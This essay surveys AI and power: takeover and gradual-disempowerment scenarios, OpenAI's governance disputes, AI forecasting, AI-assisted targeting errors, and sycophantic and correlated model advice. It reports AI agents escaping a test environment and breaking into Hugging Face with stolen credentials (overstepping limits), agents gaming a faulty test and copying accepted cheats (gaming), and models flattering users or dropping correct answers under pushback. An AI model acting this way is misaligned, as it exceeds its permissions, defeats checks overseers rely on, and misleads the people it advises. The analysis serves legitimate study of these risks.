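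Another commenter, in Forethought's discussion on LessWrong, answered that every dictator so far has needed other people. Hitler protected his inner circle while he needed it, but with AI he could have replaced almost everyone. The reply was that most human desires, even the desire to be feared, are about other humans. A dictatorship can also still end as long as people survive.

Davidson wrote when AI systems had fewer chances to misbehave. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment. The agents had then used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models shared by developers, to get information they needed for a task. That looks more like reckless pursuit of a goal than cruelty, which fits the worry about training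 AI to finish tasks. The incident weakens the claim that AI will be nicer than people in practice, but it is little evidence of what AI would do with the world if it had already won.

It may also be hard to tell a human takeover from an AI takeover. *New 80k problem profile* reports the complaint that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so nobody could tell at the time which kind was under way. A ruler whose advisers, guards and censors were all AI might not know either.

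### The unilateralist's curse

People who mean well can also do great harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider several people who each have the power to do something that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will go ahead more often than is good for the group, even if they all care only about the common good.

Suppose that releasing a new AI system would have a true value of −1, so nobody should do it. Five developers each estimate the value with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and each releases the system if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would release it about 16% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 58%. With ten developers, that chance is about 82%.

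*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner is often whoever most overestimated the item's value. Both situations select people for their mistakes rather than their character, so the developer who goes ahead may be more optimistic than the other four without being more selfish.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. If the five developers released the system only when at least three thought it worthwhile, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 3%. Giving each developer a veto would be too strict, because even if the system were truly worth +1, there would be only a 42% chance that all five approved.

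*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view of acting alone. The arithmetic can support this view when most of the disputed projects are good. If a project's true value is +1, at least one of the five will almost certainly go ahead, while a majority vote would block it about 3% of the time. Whistleblowers also act alone, often against the wishes of everyone around them.

The model fits AI companies in one important way, because a single release can affect everyone, but it fits badly in others. Companies gain money and prestige from going ahead, so they may release a harmful system even when they judge the risk correctly. Their mistakes are also correlated, because they read the same research and hire each other's staff. If half of the variation in each developer's error came from shared evidence, the chance of a mistaken release would be about 41% instead of 58%.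 A company that expects a rival to go ahead anyway may also see little point in holding back. Nobody seems to have measured the size of any of these effects for AI companies.

The curse also conflicts with one of the safeguards against coups. Having more independent companies at the frontier makes it harder for any one to dominate, but more likely that one will do something reckless. A possible compromise is to let many groups use and inspect the most capable systems but require several of them to approve a dangerous step, though somebody would have to enforce the decision on a company that disagreed.

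### OpenAI's board, its staff and its safety researchers

OpenAI tried to solve this problem inside a single company. It began as a nonprofit, and when it set up a business to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors' duty was to see that AI benefited humanity, not to make money for investors.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

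One of those directors was Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In October 2025, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for other directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. But much of his evidence came from one other executive, Mira Murati, and he said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly about Altman's removal.

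OpenAI's later leadership gave a different account. A law firm reviewed the episode for the new board and reported in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the old directors had broken down, but that his conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the decision. When former director Helen Toner publicly accused Altman of misleading the board, the new chairman replied that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

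The people who could refuse to cooperate had a decisive influence, but they used it to protect the chief executive, Sam Altman, from the board meant to oversee him. Their possible reasons included loyalty, the board's failure to explain itself, and a planned sale of their shares. If AI had been doing their work, their threat to leave would have had little effect, and the outcome would have depended on whether the board or Altman controlled the AI systems.

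A second dispute concerns people with much less power. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it.

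OpenAI accuses the three of a "breach of trust" and says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details. It denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

The three dispute this. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and says that talking to METR was his job. Wang says she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. In their joint letter, the three say that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and they deny leaking to the press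 concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, especially if rivals or hostile governments could use those secrets to build dangerous AI. But a company that wanted to get rid of awkward researchers could give the same reason and withhold the same details. The letter's main concern is that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access, and that the remaining staff will be afraid to speak up. An independent investigator who could read the messages in question could settle much of the dispute without publishing them.

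Meanwhile, US government policy was leaving more to the companies. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a commitment that the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The text describes the commitment as "morally binding", leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and names no public authority to receive reports or punish violations. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that a board may struggle to discipline a popular chief executive. The government can still intervene, which is the basis for nonplus's low estimate for company leaders, but the commitment does not make it better at noticing when it should.

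### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose their influence without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, the state and culture serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. Companies need employees and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even an unfair government has some reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI gradually takes over the work, that reason weakens, although no single step looks like a seizure of power.

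Changes in one area can speed up changes in another. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's earnings and spending. A general strike would soon leave it short of money. If AI companies came to pay 80% instead, the government could survive the strike but would have to avoid upsetting the companies, which could then win laws that let them replace more workers. Forethought compares this to countries that rely on oil or minerals, whose governments often become less accountable because they depend less on taxing their citizens.

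Elections might continue throughout. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an America where candidates compete to offer voters the most generous handouts and most people are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

Gradual disempowerment could leave even the oligarchs without real control. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that even if every AI system obeyed its owner, civilisation could head towards outcomes nobody wants, probably something like growth for its own sake. A company that waits for its human managers to understand each decision will lose business to one that does not. The owners may all regret the result, but any of them who stopped alone would lose out to the others.

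In that situation, choosing better leaders would help much less than it would against a coup. A conscientious chief executive who kept people in charge would lose customers, and a conscientious president might worry about falling behind a rival country. The process would favour the institutions that depended least on people, whatever their leaders' character.

The argument is hard to test in advance. Norway has prospered from its oil and stayed a democracy, although it was a democracy long before it found the oil. Voters who still had real elections could also tax AI companies and share out the money before losing their bargaining power. Early signs of trouble would include workers receiving a smaller share of national income and providing a smaller share of tax revenue, and governments paying less attention to public opinion as both shares fell.

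The remedies for coups and for gradual disempowerment can conflict. Rivalry between several powerful AI companies makes it harder for one leader to take over, but it also pushes each company to replace people faster. An agreement to slow down would ease that pressure, but whoever enforced it would need considerable power over all the companies.

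## What advanced AI changes about the quality of decisions

AI that could replace a ruler's soldiers and officials could also give that ruler, or a small town council, better advice than most human experts. How much this would improve decisions depends partly on how closely they resemble the problems AI is best at. By late 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. A computer can check every step of a suitably written proof, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. Most institutional decisions have no such check. A government that goes to war or cuts taxes may wait years for the results, and it never learns what would have happened otherwise.

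### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters on the Brier score, where lower is better. In 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. The institute later projected, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that AI would catch up around November 2026.

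AI seems to have caught up sooner. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the institute reported that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions from betting and forecasting sites, which often call for judgement about one-off events. But forecasters see the site's current odds on these questions, so a good score partly reflects what other people already know.

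The human scores are also old. Superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data may matter more than judgement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But its other reply, *Not So Fast*, makes a fair point about one question that no cabinet needs answered, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

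A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. Both teams answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of old scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far. A score of zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means, roughly, that the professionals gave a 61% probability to what happened where the AI team gave 50%.

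| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was so small that chance could easily explain it, though four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores also support his change of mind.

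An institution can use AI to get forecasts nearly as good as those of the best human forecasters, probably for much less money. But a finance minister choosing between two tax plans needs a forecast for each, and will see the results of only the plan the government adopts. A good record on ordinary questions is some reason to trust the forecast for the rejected plan, but not a strong one, because a forecaster can learn that governments often prepare for bank runs shortly before they happen without knowing whether the preparations help.

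### What governments have done with AI

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used an AI tool to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool flagged more than 2,000, ProPublica reported that June. It read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A current model would read the whole contract and get the price right, but the contract still would not show whether a particular hospital had staff who could do the work instead.

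American forces also nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report, according to a CNN story that Schuler (2026) summarises in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship*. An analyst had used a chatbot, which produced the false claim that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation, as Mehta (2026) reports in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

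On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Nobody had caught the mistake before the strike. American forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggests which unit should attack a target and how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

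Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, interviewed by Bloomberg, blamed outdated records, outdated satellite images and too much trust in Maven. American databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls seem to have separated the school from the base by 2017. One analyst had noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is not clear why.

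Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software failed, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in the intelligence. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had also quoted sources who blamed people. A United Nations inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, so much of what we know about Maven's role comes from unnamed officials.

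Planners without AI could have made the same mistake from the same database. But they could hardly have prepared more than 1,000 targets for a single day, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time to confirm each one. Suppose one record in 500 wrongly lists a school or clinic as a military site, and a careful review catches four out of five such mistakes. If staff review 200 targets and attack those that pass, they have about an 8% chance of hitting a school or clinic. If they attack 1,000 without review, they will hit two on average. People also chose to have fewer reviewers. The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had lost about 90% of their staff, and none of the remaining staff looked at the Minab site before the launch.

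A government can choose targets faster without knowing whether the attacks will achieve anything. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. American officials made a similar mistake in Vietnam when they took counts of enemy dead as a sign that they were winning.

Good records would at least show whether such systems help, but an American military spokesperson said there is "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes used AI (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. AI might still prevent some of these mistakes. The Decoder reports that the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, and that some targeting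 experts hope automatic checks against such sources would flag similar errors. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some.

### Advice that agrees with the leader

Even a well-informed adviser is of little use if it mostly agrees with whoever is asking. Companies train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that take their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers on questions about personal conduct. The models approved of what the user had done about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering answers about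 a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to make up, and they rated those answers as better.

Models can also give in to users on factual questions. For *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. In about 15% of cases, the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither involved anyone running a government, so the rates for a minister today could be quite different.

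A little flattery can make advice much less useful. Suppose that half the policies a president favours are good, and that an honest adviser judges them correctly 80% of the time. When this adviser approves of a policy, there is an 80% chance that it is good. A flattering adviser reaches the same judgements but turns half of its objections into approval. When it approves of a policy, there is only a 60% chance that the policy is good. Its remaining objections are as reliable as the honest adviser's, but the president hears half as many.

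A president could avoid some of this by asking for advice without revealing a preference. Developers could also train models to disagree more, and an AI adviser has no job or life to lose by disagreeing. An AI adviser that reliably obeyed a dictator would remove the trade-off between loyalty and competence in Egorov and Sonin's model. Better advice might prevent a foolish war, but it would also help the dictator stay in power.

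### Many institutions with the same adviser

A second opinion from another model is worth less if both models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one test, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

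Suppose that twenty governments each ask an AI model whether a new kind of bank loan is safe, and that any model is right 90% of the time. If they use twenty unrelated models, two governments on average will get bad advice. If they all use the same model, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all twenty will get bad advice and a 90% chance that none will. Two countries in a banking crisis can borrow from the other eighteen, but if all twenty are in crisis, none of them can lend to the others. Agreement among the twenty would also be no further evidence that the advice was right, because Condorcet's theorem requires independent mistakes.

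Simply adding more systems does not solve the problem. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best, probably because many of the others were weak. Human advisers share errors too, but nobody seems to have measured whether a dozen leading models share more errors than a dozen leading economists.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

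Institutions are also starting to give work to groups of AI agents, which can learn bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six models. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and failed correct code. Agents could honestly accept the failure or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

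When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted earlier and whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Hume blamed party approval for dishonesty in public life, and the system's acceptance seems to have had a similar effect. When agents were also told that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, the share who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

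That is still a large share, so permission doesn't fully explain the cheating. The cheat also showed the agents how to pass a test that no honest code could pass. Although an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated. An inspector who catches a cheat may therefore need to hide it from other agents.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, one agent set up to cheat led 30% of the others to cheat within a few rounds, and warnings reduced that to 12%.

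The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. All the tasks involved programming, so we don't know whether agents that process benefit claims or tax returns would behave the same way. But benefit and tax offices also have targets that staff can meet dishonestly, for instance by closing difficult cases without solving them. An agency that tested each agent in isolation could easily miss the problem.

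### Whether overseers benefit as much as rulers

Optimists can accept all of this and still expect AI to improve decisions, because good advice used to be scarce. A village council with no advisers has more to gain from AI than a president with hundreds. Cheap expertise could also help the people who oversee governments. A legislator with three assistants could use AI to check a thousand-page budget overnight. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, already publishes AI forecasts, with the reasoning behind them, next to those of human experts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, which any voter can read.

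But overseers need information as well as intelligence. In March 2026, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the defence secretary what part Maven had played in choosing the Minab school as a target. The Pentagon had not answered publicly by late September, according to Torpey. Better AI would not have helped them find records that the Pentagon had not released. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, notes that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after such a strike. Overseers could make far more use of AI if they had a legal right to the data.

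A trial in local government could test the optimists' case. Researchers could give AI advice on spending decisions to a random half of 600 councils. Separately, they could give AI to the auditors and opposition councillors in a random half of all 600. This would show whether decisions improve more when AI helps the people in charge, the people who check them, or both. One useful measure would be the share of failing projects that councils cancel, with independent engineers judging which projects are failing. If AI raised that share from 20% to 30%, comparing 300 councils with the other 300 would have about an 80% chance of detecting the change.

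The same trial could test for flattery and shared mistakes. The researchers would tell the AI which option the mayor preferred in only half of the councils that receive advice. They could also give different councils different models and check whether those with the same model made the same mistakes. They would need to publish their measures in advance and collect the results from people who work for neither the councils nor the AI companies.
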